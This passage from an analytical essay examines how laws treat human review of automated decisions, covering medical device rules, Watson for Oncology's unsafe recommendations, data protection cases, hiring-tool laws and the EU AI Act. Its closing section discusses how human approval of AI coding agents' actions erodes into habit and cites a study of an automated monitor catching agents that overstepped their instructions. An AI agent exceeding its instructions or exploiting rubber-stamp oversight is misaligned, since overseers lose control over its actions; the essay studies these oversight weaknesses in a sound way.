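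For several years, the official European position was that manufacturers could not count information given to users as reducing risk. The European Commission formally objected to the standard in 2010. The 2012 European edition, published in Britain as BSI's *BS EN ISO 14971:2012* (2012), kept the standard's requirements but added annexes listing seven ways in which they differed from EU law. The seventh concerned the law's requirement at the time that manufacturers inform users about residual risks, those that remained after other controls. According to the annexes, this information therefore could not reduce the risks any further, so manufacturers "shall not attribute any additional risk reduction" to it.

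The fifth difference was that manufacturers had to apply every type of control that would improve safety, even if the first had already made the risk acceptable. They therefore had to provide useful warnings but could not count them as reducing the risk. The certification company LRQA explains in its document *ISO 14971* that, in practice, a risk score should not fall when the only new control is a label or a warning in the instructions.

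Many people in the industry thought this went too far. A group of notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices for the European market, worked with manufacturers' associations on a reply, the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). It separates information for safety, meaning instructions on what users should do or avoid, from disclosure of residual risk, meaning descriptions of what may still go wrong. For example, an instruction to calibrate a device can prevent a wrong measurement. Telling a patient that radiation therapy may redden the skin doesn't prevent the reddening, but it may help the patient decide whether to have the treatment.

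The group would let manufacturers count instructions, but not disclosure, as reducing risk, and it asked assessors to check that the instructions were effective. The Commission had not accepted the paper, according to its front page. Several members of the group worked for device makers, which stood to benefit. The distinction between instructions and disclosure is still sound, because some instructions clearly prevent accidents when people follow them.

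The strict rule had a different advantage. Because it didn't count warnings as reducing risk, manufacturers couldn't use them to avoid paying for a safer design. The device had to be acceptable even if nobody read the manual, and the benefits office could set a similar minimum standard for its software.

The Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the older law, largely adopts the distinction. It lists information for safety and training among the risk controls, and separately requires manufacturers to tell users about residual risks. This removed the wording that the seventh difference relied on. ISO published a new edition of the standard in 2019 and confirmed it in March 2025 (ISO, 2019). A European amendment in December 2021 added annexes, which BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended* describes as showing a stronger relationship between the standard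 and the law. Van Vroonhoven, a member of the 2014 group, says no differences of the earlier kind remain.

Manufacturers may therefore claim some credit for instructions today, but they have to justify it. BSI accepts that information about proper use can make an error less likely, but it urges caution and warns that information alone may not be enough. It still gives no credit for warnings about residual risk. The maker of the cancer software could support its claim with a test in which oncologists review cases with planted errors. If they caught half of the dangerous recommendations after reading the manual and fewer without it, the manual would deserve some credit. The maker would still have to explain why it hadn't built the filter.

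### The American exemption

In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. One is clinical decision support, software that helps clinicians choose a test, diagnosis or treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, sets out the four conditions in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, the software must meet all of them:

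1. It must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It must display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose must include enabling the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on them.

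The first two conditions restrict the data that the software may use, and the other two depend on the clinician. The deletion test is easy to apply here because software that gives the same advice directly to patients, without a professional, remains a regulated device.

The fourth condition concerns whether the developer intends the software to let clinicians review the basis for a recommendation. It doesn't require evidence that they will do so, or that they will notice when a recommendation is wrong. Congress kept some protection against serious mistakes. The exemption doesn't cover software that meets the criteria for the highest-risk class of devices, and the health secretary can withdraw it from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

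### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 version

The FDA first issued final guidance on these conditions in September 2022, also under the title *Clinical Decision Support Software*, and interpreted the exemption narrowly. Software failed the third condition if it supported an urgent decision or gave a specific answer, such as a single recommended treatment or a risk score for a particular disease.

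Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added requirements not in the statute and was holding back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA rejected a petition against the guidance in January 2025, then relaxed some of the positions it had defended, according to the National Law Review. It published the revision on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction.

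The FDA commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) found it unusual that the agency had not asked for public comment on a revision of this size.

Software for urgent decisions is still a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency no longer counts under the third condition but still matters under the fourth. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias. This reasoning is sensible but incomplete, because flawed advice also misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial, who were not in a hurry.

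The larger change concerns software that gives a single answer. Such software still fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency's examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic and software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble. The FDA will continue to regulate software that predicts this risk for the next 24 hours.

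This policy is less secure for developers than the exemption, because the software is still legally a device and the FDA can change its enforcement policy without Congress. Another problem is that the developer normally has to judge in advance when only one option is appropriate. If that judgement is wrong for a patient, the clinician sees only one drug, which may make the mistake harder to notice.

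To satisfy the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, how they built and tested it, and how well it performed in studies. The software should also alert the clinician when patient information is missing. The FDA adds that developers may "in some cases" need usability tests to check whether their approach works. Docnotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026) calls this condition the "most important and most subjective part" of the guidance.

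### What developers no longer have to do

Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that exempt software doesn't have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices, either before or after it goes on sale. Device makers generally have to register with the FDA, run a quality management system, and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their products. Depending on the device's risk, they may also need FDA clearance or approval before sale. Many low-risk devices don't need either, so the exemption doesn't always spare software a review it would otherwise have faced. Patients can still sue over exempt software, and a hospital can still insist on its own trial of the software.

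Because clinicians are expected to check the software, the exemption removes the developer's duty to investigate and report serious malfunctions. A doctor who rejects a dangerous recommendation protects one patient, but that doctor's complaint may also protect patients in other hospitals if the developer has to investigate and report the problem. Removing this duty also makes it harder to learn whether clinicians' checks are working.

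There is a good case for exempting some software. Doctors have long consulted textbooks and guidelines that don't need FDA approval, and software that finds the right page faster shouldn't need much more regulation than the book. For example, a doctor can check a drug interaction warning against the drug's official label in a minute or two, and delaying a tool that gives these warnings could harm patients. Clinicians may also know things missing from the record, such as a patient's refusal to accept a certain side effect.

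The argument is weaker for a recommendation from a statistical model. An oncologist can read how the developer trained the model but can't repeat the calculation for a particular patient. The FDA's guidance allows developers to use machine learning as long as they describe the method adequately. "Reviewing the basis" can therefore mean checking a fact against its source or just deciding whether a method sounds trustworthy, and the second kind of review will catch fewer errors.

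Showing sources may not solve the problem, since citations made wrong answers more persuasive in Chanda and colleagues' trial. The explanation that qualifies software for the exemption could have the same effect, which is a reason to test how clinicians respond to it.

### A chemotherapy recommender under both systems

Consider software that takes a patient's diagnosis and personal details from the medical record, searches a database of clinical studies, and ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for an oncologist. The FDA uses almost the same product as an example of exempt software. The developer has to explain how it selected the studies and ranked the drugs, provide the full reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, and show the warnings on each drug's label. Small changes to the product can change its status:

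| Version of the software | Status in the United States | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks drugs and provides all of this information | Not a device | An oncologist can review the basis for the ranking |
| Gives the same ranking without the full reports or the best-matching studies | Device | An oncologist can't review the basis properly |
| Names one drug because only one is clinically appropriate, and meets the other conditions | Device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules | The 2026 policy on single answers |
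| Also analyses the patient's scans | Device | It fails the condition on medical images |
| Warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Device | It gives a specific answer for an urgent decision |

The second version's status is inferred from how the FDA treats similar software for depression. The first two versions rank the drugs in the same way and make the same mistakes, but only the second has to meet the device rules. The developer can avoid those rules by adding documents, without making the ranking any more accurate.

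The FDA's example also assumes that the oncologist has enough time and training to assess the studies. If a hospital gives its oncologists 15 minutes for each patient, few of them will read several full reports. The software's legal status in the United States depends on its intended use, so a staff shortage at one hospital would not automatically change that status.

In Europe, all five versions would be devices. Under Rule 11 of the European Union's regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four main risk classes. It moves up to class IIb if a decision could cause serious harm, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body must take part in assessing software in any of these classes. The rule covers software whose output someone else uses to make a decision, so a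 doctor's involvement doesn't exempt the product.

The clinician's role may still affect the software's risk class. For critical conditions, non-binding guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group suggests class III for software that diagnoses or treats the patient, IIb for software that drives a clinician's decisions, and IIa for software that only informs them. A developer therefore has some incentive to say that its product only informs clinicians. But even at class IIa, it has to manage risks in the required order, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act may add further duties.

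For the recommender, that order means the developer would first design the software not to rank a drug that would be dangerous for the patient. The developer would then consider protections such as a block when important information is missing, and would rely on instructions to the oncologist for the remaining risk. In the United States, the developer of the first version could go straight to informing the oncologist. A careful company would probably build the other protections anyway, but the device rules would not require them.

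### Watson for Oncology

IBM sold software of this kind called Watson for Oncology, which took information about a cancer patient and suggested treatments. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped train it. IBM had not taken it through the FDA's device review. In October 2017, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported that IBM had lobbied Congress to keep such software free of device regulation.

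In July 2018, the same reporters published details from internal IBM presentations given the previous summer. According to the slides, there were "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" because of how IBM engineers and the New York doctors had trained the system. They had used a small number of synthetic (invented) patient cases, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. The recommendations reflected the views of a few specialists for each cancer.

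In one example, Watson suggested chemotherapy together with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label carried a prominent warning about severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the recommendation had been part of a test and did not involve a real patient. IBM said it had improved the product in response to feedback.

The documents are good evidence that Watson produced unsafe recommendations and that people inside IBM knew about them. They don't show that any patient received a dangerous treatment because of Watson, and STAT did not identify anyone who had been harmed. They also don't contain enough information to calculate what share of the recommendations were unsafe.

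They also do not show that doctors were an effective safeguard. An oncologist would probably have noticed the danger of giving bevacizumab to a bleeding patient, but other mistakes may have been less obvious. One doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM that the hospital could not use the product for most cases. This suggests that some doctors protected their patients by ignoring Watson, but their good judgment does not justify buying the software.

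Published studies of Watson mostly measured how often its suggestions agreed with doctors' decisions. In the best known, Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) compared its suggestions with the decisions of a panel of cancer specialists in India for 638 patients with breast cancer. They found agreement in 93% of cases, counting a case as agreement if the panel's choice was among the treatments Watson recommended or listed for consideration. The result is evidence that Watson often included a treatment that specialists would choose. But the panel decided without seeing Watson's advice, so the study could not measure how often doctors would reject a bad suggestion.

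The lack of reported harm is also weaker evidence than it would be for a regulated device. If an oncologist followed a poor recommendation and the patient died, the death might look like a result of the cancer. To report the harm, someone would have had to suspect the software, compare the treatment with the alternatives and tell IBM or a regulator. No device-reporting system was set up to make sure that happened.

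## Legal protections that depend on whether a person takes part in a decision

Some laws protect people from automated decisions only if no person takes part, or if the person's part is too small to count. An organisation can therefore escape some of its duties by adding a person. In the United States, a software developer can similarly avoid the medical device rules by letting a clinician review the basis for a recommendation. The software still makes the same errors, so the people affected are worse off unless the added person catches enough errors to make up for the missing protections.

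Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for a group of jobs. Software ranks the CVs, and recruiters read the top 50 and decide whom to interview. People have taken part in choosing the interviewees, but nobody has read the other 1,950 CVs. If 40 of those came from applicants the recruiters would have wanted to meet, the recruiters can't catch the software's errors, however carefully they work.

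### The word "solely" in Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of a loan or job application can have such effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also give people meaningful information about the logic involved.

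If a person takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, but the rest of the regulation does. An employer could be tempted to have a recruiter approve the software's rejections in batches to avoid Article 22.

In guidelines revised in 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, then the group of EU national data protection authorities, warned that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's results without influencing them doesn't count as human involvement. Under the guidelines, organisations should also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

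This requirement rules out the batch approvals, but it doesn't specify how many errors the reviewer must catch. A recruiter who reads every file and overturns a few rejections has influenced some results, so they could well meet the requirement even if they miss 90% of the software's mistakes.

### SCHUFA and the influence of a score

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which one company calculated a score and another made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

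The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The judges were worried about a gap in protection, because if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

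The ruling makes it harder to avoid these protections by having a person merely sign off on an automated result. By the same reasoning, a company that ranks CVs might be making the decision itself if recruiters reject nearly everyone it ranks low, though the case concerned credit and the Court has not applied the ruling to hiring. The Court also didn't say how heavily a person must rely on a score before producing the score counts as making the decision. A high rate of agreement would not be enough to show overreliance, since loan officers who assess each application themselves will still often agree with a score that is usually right.

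In February 2025 the Court strengthened the right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the credit company claims trade secrecy, it has to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. The ruling helps people affected by decisions that fall under Article 22, but it also gives companies another reason to keep their decisions outside that article.

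In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. The change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Full automation would be easier to justify, so companies would have less need for a token reviewer. This proposal is separate from the amendments to the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2026.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

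Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new provisions, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A minister can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

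The Act also allows British organisations to make most significant decisions without a person, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. When they do, they must tell the people affected about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest it. An organisation whose reviewers are meaningfully involved doesn't have to offer these safeguards.

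This approach has some merit because an employer can openly automate its first round and then have a recruiter properly review the applicants who object. That recruiter would have the applicant's own account of what went wrong, which a person approving 2,000 rankings would not. But many rejected applicants will not object, because they don't know what the software got wrong or have moved on to the next application. Employers can't rely on appeals to catch the errors in those cases.

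It is also sometimes hard to judge whether a person's involvement is "meaningful". Batch approval should not qualify, but a recruiter's 30-second review of each CV, with the software's score beside it, might or might not, depending on what regulators and courts decide.

### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, comparing its results for people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city.

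The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces discretionary decisions. The city's rules interpret this narrowly. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

Official weights can misrepresent how much a person influences a decision. Suppose an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40% and a recruiter's rating 60%, and concludes that the law doesn't apply. If the recruiter rates almost everyone 7 or 8 out of 10, those ratings separate most applicants by at most 0.6 points (1 × 0.6). The software's scores run from 1 to 10, so they can separate applicants by up to 3.6 points (9 × 0.4). The software's scores would determine most of the ranking.

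For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit, but the other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a hiring algorithm, or may have used one only for jobs outside the city. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tool because their recruiters had enough influence over the hiring decision.

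If 20 of the 391 employers had used covered tools, 18 reports would mean that 90% had published their audits, but the figure would be 9% if 200 had used them. An outsider can't tell which is closer, because an employer that decides the law doesn't apply has no duty to say so.

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. This is better evidence that the city was missing violations than the website search, but the additional cases are only potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate the rate of non-compliance for the whole city.

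The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools. The low number is weak evidence that employers behaved well, since an applicant who never receives a notice may not know that software was involved. Complaining was also difficult. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three quarters did not reach the department.

### What a reviewer must do in California

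The California Privacy Protection Agency has written a more specific test. Its regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using automated decision-making technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the rules on it. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A business avoids them if a person is involved who does all of the following:

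- knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Otherwise the business must notify people before using the technology and, if they ask, explain how it used the technology to reach a decision about them. In many cases it must also let them opt out. Exceptions include some hiring tools that work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

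The requirement to review other relevant information is the most demanding. A recruiter who reads the top 50 CVs has not reviewed the information about the other 1,950 applicants. Reading all 2,000 at three minutes each would take 100 hours, which is much of the time the employer bought the software to save. An employer that wants to fall outside the rules would have to pay for a substantive review, which is a clear improvement on the New York test.

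A recruiter could meet all three conditions and still accept most of the software's mistakes. The physicians in the Pakistani trial described earlier had training, time and full authority to ignore the AI, but its errors still lowered their scores. An earlier draft of the California rules would have included many such cases because it also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The agency dropped that wording in 2025 after objections that it was too broad.

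Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations on employment discrimination have expressly covered automated systems that make a decision or help a person make one. Employers must keep the related records for four years and can be liable for discrimination even if a recruiter made the final choice. A court may also consider whether the employer tested the system for bias. An employer with diligent recruiters could therefore be exempt from the state's privacy rules on automated decisions but still be subject to the civil rights rules when using the same software.

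### Classification by purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to what they are for. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. One group of these systems is intended for uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

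The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19, states that a person's involvement can't change a system's purpose and so "has no effect on the classification". In one of its examples, a tool that ranks job candidates is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, summarises the guidelines as offering no human-in-the-loop exemption.

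The benefits office's software would be high-risk too, since Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. The supplier of the cheaper system could not avoid the requirements by arguing that the office has reviewers.

The software has to meet the same requirements however carefully recruiters check its ranking, mainly because the supplier has to classify the system before selling it. At that point, the supplier can't know how many recruiters each customer will employ or how quickly they will work. This can seem unfair to careful employers, since recruiters who read all 2,000 CVs and record their own choices before seeing the ranking provide a much stronger check than recruiters who read only the top 50.

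The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The guidelines still appear to be a draft in early December 2026. The European Commission's help page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* invited comments until July 23, before formal adoption. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

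The requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives the dates as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The rules for Annex III systems, including CV-ranking tools, will apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready.

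According to the European Commission, the Act generally covers high-risk systems already in use only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### The four exemptions in Article 6(3)

A supplier may still classify an Annex III system as not high-risk if it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3). These cover systems that typically do not materially influence a decision. The Commission's draft gives examples that show how little the software may do:

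| Exemption | Example that could qualify | Change that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Confirming an applicant's professional licence in an official register | Scoring or ranking the applicants |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in an assessment a person has finished | Proposing a substantially different assessment |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking anonymised records of past hiring for possible bias | Replacing the earlier decisions without proper human review |
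| Preparatory task | Organising CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Recommending whom to interview |

The boundaries between the exemptions aren't always clear. For example, the draft describes the CV database as a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. For a supplier, the more important boundary is between organising information and evaluating it. Even labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" probably goes beyond a narrow procedural task.

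Human involvement may help show that an exemption applies. For example, if a person has already completed an assessment, the software can only be improving or comparing it. The exemption for detecting patterns relies on a person most directly, because the software's findings may lead someone to change an earlier decision. The Commission says the human review must then be meaningful and comprehensive, and must take account of what the original assessor considered. This arrangement reverses the running example, in which recruiters check the software's work.

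None of the exemptions applies if the system profiles people. A tool that predicts from a CV how well someone would do a job evaluates that person, so a CV-ranking tool will normally be high-risk even if its supplier describes the ranking as preparation. Suppliers also can't avoid the rules by splitting a tool into modules that each look harmless, because the Commission would treat the modules as one system if together they materially influence a decision about someone.

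The ban on profiling makes it harder to use AI to measure human checks. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system looks for departures from a company's usual recruitment decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. It could otherwise qualify as detecting patterns, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. An organisation can avoid this by analysing anonymised decisions, but then it can't identify a recruiter who approves everything. It could instead plant errors and count the results, which would not require an AI system.

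Suppliers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, and there is no separate assessment of whether an exempt system still poses a significant risk. The Commission wants suppliers to interpret the conditions narrowly, because Article 6(3) is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights, among other things. A supplier must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can reclassify the system and impose a fine if the supplier misclassified it to avoid the rules.

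The EU's registration requirement deals with part of the problem found in New York, where researchers could not distinguish an employer that thought its tool was exempt from one that ignored the law. A supplier that relies on Article 6(3) should at least leave a record that an authority can challenge, but a supplier that wrongly decides Annex III doesn't cover its product at all would leave none.

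### Oversight of the risks that remain

For high-risk systems, a human check is an additional requirement. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law as amended by July 2026, states that oversight should reduce risks "in particular where such risks persist" after the supplier has applied the other requirements. Similarly, European medical device law puts safe design before warnings to the user.

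But "in particular" doesn't mean "only", and the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy without setting a figure for CV-ranking or benefits software. The supplier of the system that gets 5% of claims wrong could therefore argue that 5% is appropriate because the office has reviewers. Article 14 gives an assessor a good reason to reject that argument, but the assessor would still have to decide what error rate is acceptable.

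Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act mentions automation bias only in the supplier's duties, even though the bias occurs in the customer's workplace and depends partly on workload, training and tiredness. A supplier can improve the screen, but it can't stop an employer from giving each recruiter 500 CVs a day. They argue that the employer's duty to provide competent and supported overseers should also cover automation bias.

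Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that suppliers may treat telling users that the bias exists as enough to meet their duty. As with any warning label, a recruiter may read the notice and carry on as before. They reject this reading of the duty because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

A supplier worried about automation bias may encourage users to distrust the system, for instance by warning them that its answers may be wrong. Recruiters may then overturn good recommendations as well as bad ones, which harms both the employer and the applicants. A regulator that looks only for signs of over-reliance would miss this problem.

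### Two people to confirm a face match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

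The rule doesn't apply to systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in their passport doesn't need a second person. If it also searched for the face in a criminal database, it would be carrying out remote identification.

The word "separately" matters, but separate checks can still fail together, as the benefits office's filter and reviewers can. The same lookalike may fool both checkers, both may have a blurred image, or both may expect the system to be right. An organisation could weaken that expectation by also giving the checkers pairs of photos that the system did not match.

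The rule also has a large exception. EU or national lawmakers may drop the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. There can be good reasons for this, such as an urgent search for a missing child when only one trained officer is on duty. But in these settings, a false match could also lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The exception doesn't require another safeguard in place of the second person, so lawmakers who use it should add one, such as a further identity check before an arrest.

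### One CV-ranking tool under six sets of rules

The table returns to the employer with 2,000 applicants and assumes that each set of rules covers the employer and the jobs.

| Rules | What a human reviewer changes | Evidence of real review |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Real involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, but the rejection of the 1,950 unread applicants probably stays within it | The reviewer has authority and competence, considers the relevant data and actually influences results |
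| UK, 2025 Act | Meaningful involvement removes the duty to offer the special safeguards | No fixed list, but the employer must consider how far the decision depends on profiling |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The tool may fall outside the law if another criterion counts at least as much and the score doesn't overrule other conclusions | The employer doesn't have to publish any |
| California, privacy rules | A reviewer who meets all three conditions takes the decision outside the rules on automated decisions | The reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision |
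| California, civil rights rules | The rules apply with or without a reviewer | None needed to settle whether the rules apply, but the employer must keep records for four years |
| EU AI Act | The tool is high-risk with or without a reviewer, and oversight is an added duty | The tool allows effective oversight, and the employer assigns competent, trained and supported people with authority |

None of the six tests requires the employer to measure what share of errors the reviewer catches. The GDPR and Californian privacy tests come closest to covering what the reviewer does, but an employer could meet both with records of the reviewer's training, authority and time spent on each file.

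Those records are still useful. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single bad decision will rarely prove automation bias, because a careful person could have made the same mistake. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions in which reviewers worked, including when they made each decision. If the log shows that a recruiter rejected 1,950 applicants in 20 minutes, each rejection took about 0.6 seconds, which is too short for a real review. A gap of three minutes is less informative, because it shows that the file was open but not that anyone read it.

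Fairness is harder to establish. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a tool whose supplier treats it as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If an employer interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the tool fails this test. Interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer may reasonably decide that the numbers are too small to prove anything, and EU discrimination law doesn't require the overseer to apply the supplier's threshold.

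From December 2, 2027, certain users of high-risk systems, including public bodies such as the benefits office, must assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before using them. The written assessment must describe how people will oversee the system, but this description does not measure how well the oversight works. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for the assessment until January 15, 2027.

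The employer could get much better evidence by having recruiters read a random sample of 100 of the 1,950 unread CVs, without seeing their ranks, because reading only the top 50 can't reveal good applicants ranked lower. At three minutes each, the sample would take five hours. If the recruiters would have interviewed four of the 100, the software has probably hidden about 78 good applicants, although with so small a sample the true number could easily be half or twice that. The employer could then decide whether to read further down the list, improve the software or stop using it to reject people.

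## Human approval of AI agents' actions and of military targets

When a person must approve an AI agent's actions or a military target, that approval can become the reason for giving software wider access, or testing it less, than anyone would otherwise accept. These approvals can be more urgent than decisions about job applications, which an employer can leave for a few days. An AI agent, software that carries out a long task by running commands and changing files, may ask its user for permission every minute and stop working until it gets an answer. Officers who approve targets in a war can face a similar queue of requests, with lives depending on their answers.

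### How many reviewers the agents need

Suppose a company runs 20 coding agents that each propose 60 actions an hour, and a programmer needs two minutes to examine one action properly. The number of reviewers it needs is:

reviewers = proposals per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

With 1,200 proposals an hour, the company needs 40 reviewers (1,200 × 2 ÷ 60), or two for every agent. The real number is higher, because proposals arrive in bursts and people need breaks. If reviewers can spend only 75% of each hour reviewing, the company needs 54.

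Few companies would pay 54 programmers to watch 20 agents. If one person reviews all the agents' actions, that person has three seconds for each. The reviewer could insist on two minutes, but would then get through only 30 actions an hour, and the 20 agents together would do half as much work as one agent that never had to wait. Everyone involved, including the reviewer, therefore has a reason to prefer three-second reviews.

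Two minutes may also be too short. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a user has to keep track of the agent's plan, earlier steps and current state while pursuing their own goal. For example, deleting a folder may be harmless unless the agent failed to copy its contents an hour earlier. They also argue that supervising agents erodes the skills that supervision requires, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. That is plausible, but some of their evidence comes from other activities, such as writing essays with AI.

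### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97% and suggests that many users were approving out of habit.

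As with overrides in the Polish employment offices, the approval rate can't show this unless someone also knows how many requests should have been rejected. If 3% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of requests, more than Anthropic's users do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer still rejected 90.3% of the test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

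Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. This suggests they pay more attention to plans, but a user may reject a safe plan just because they want the program built differently.

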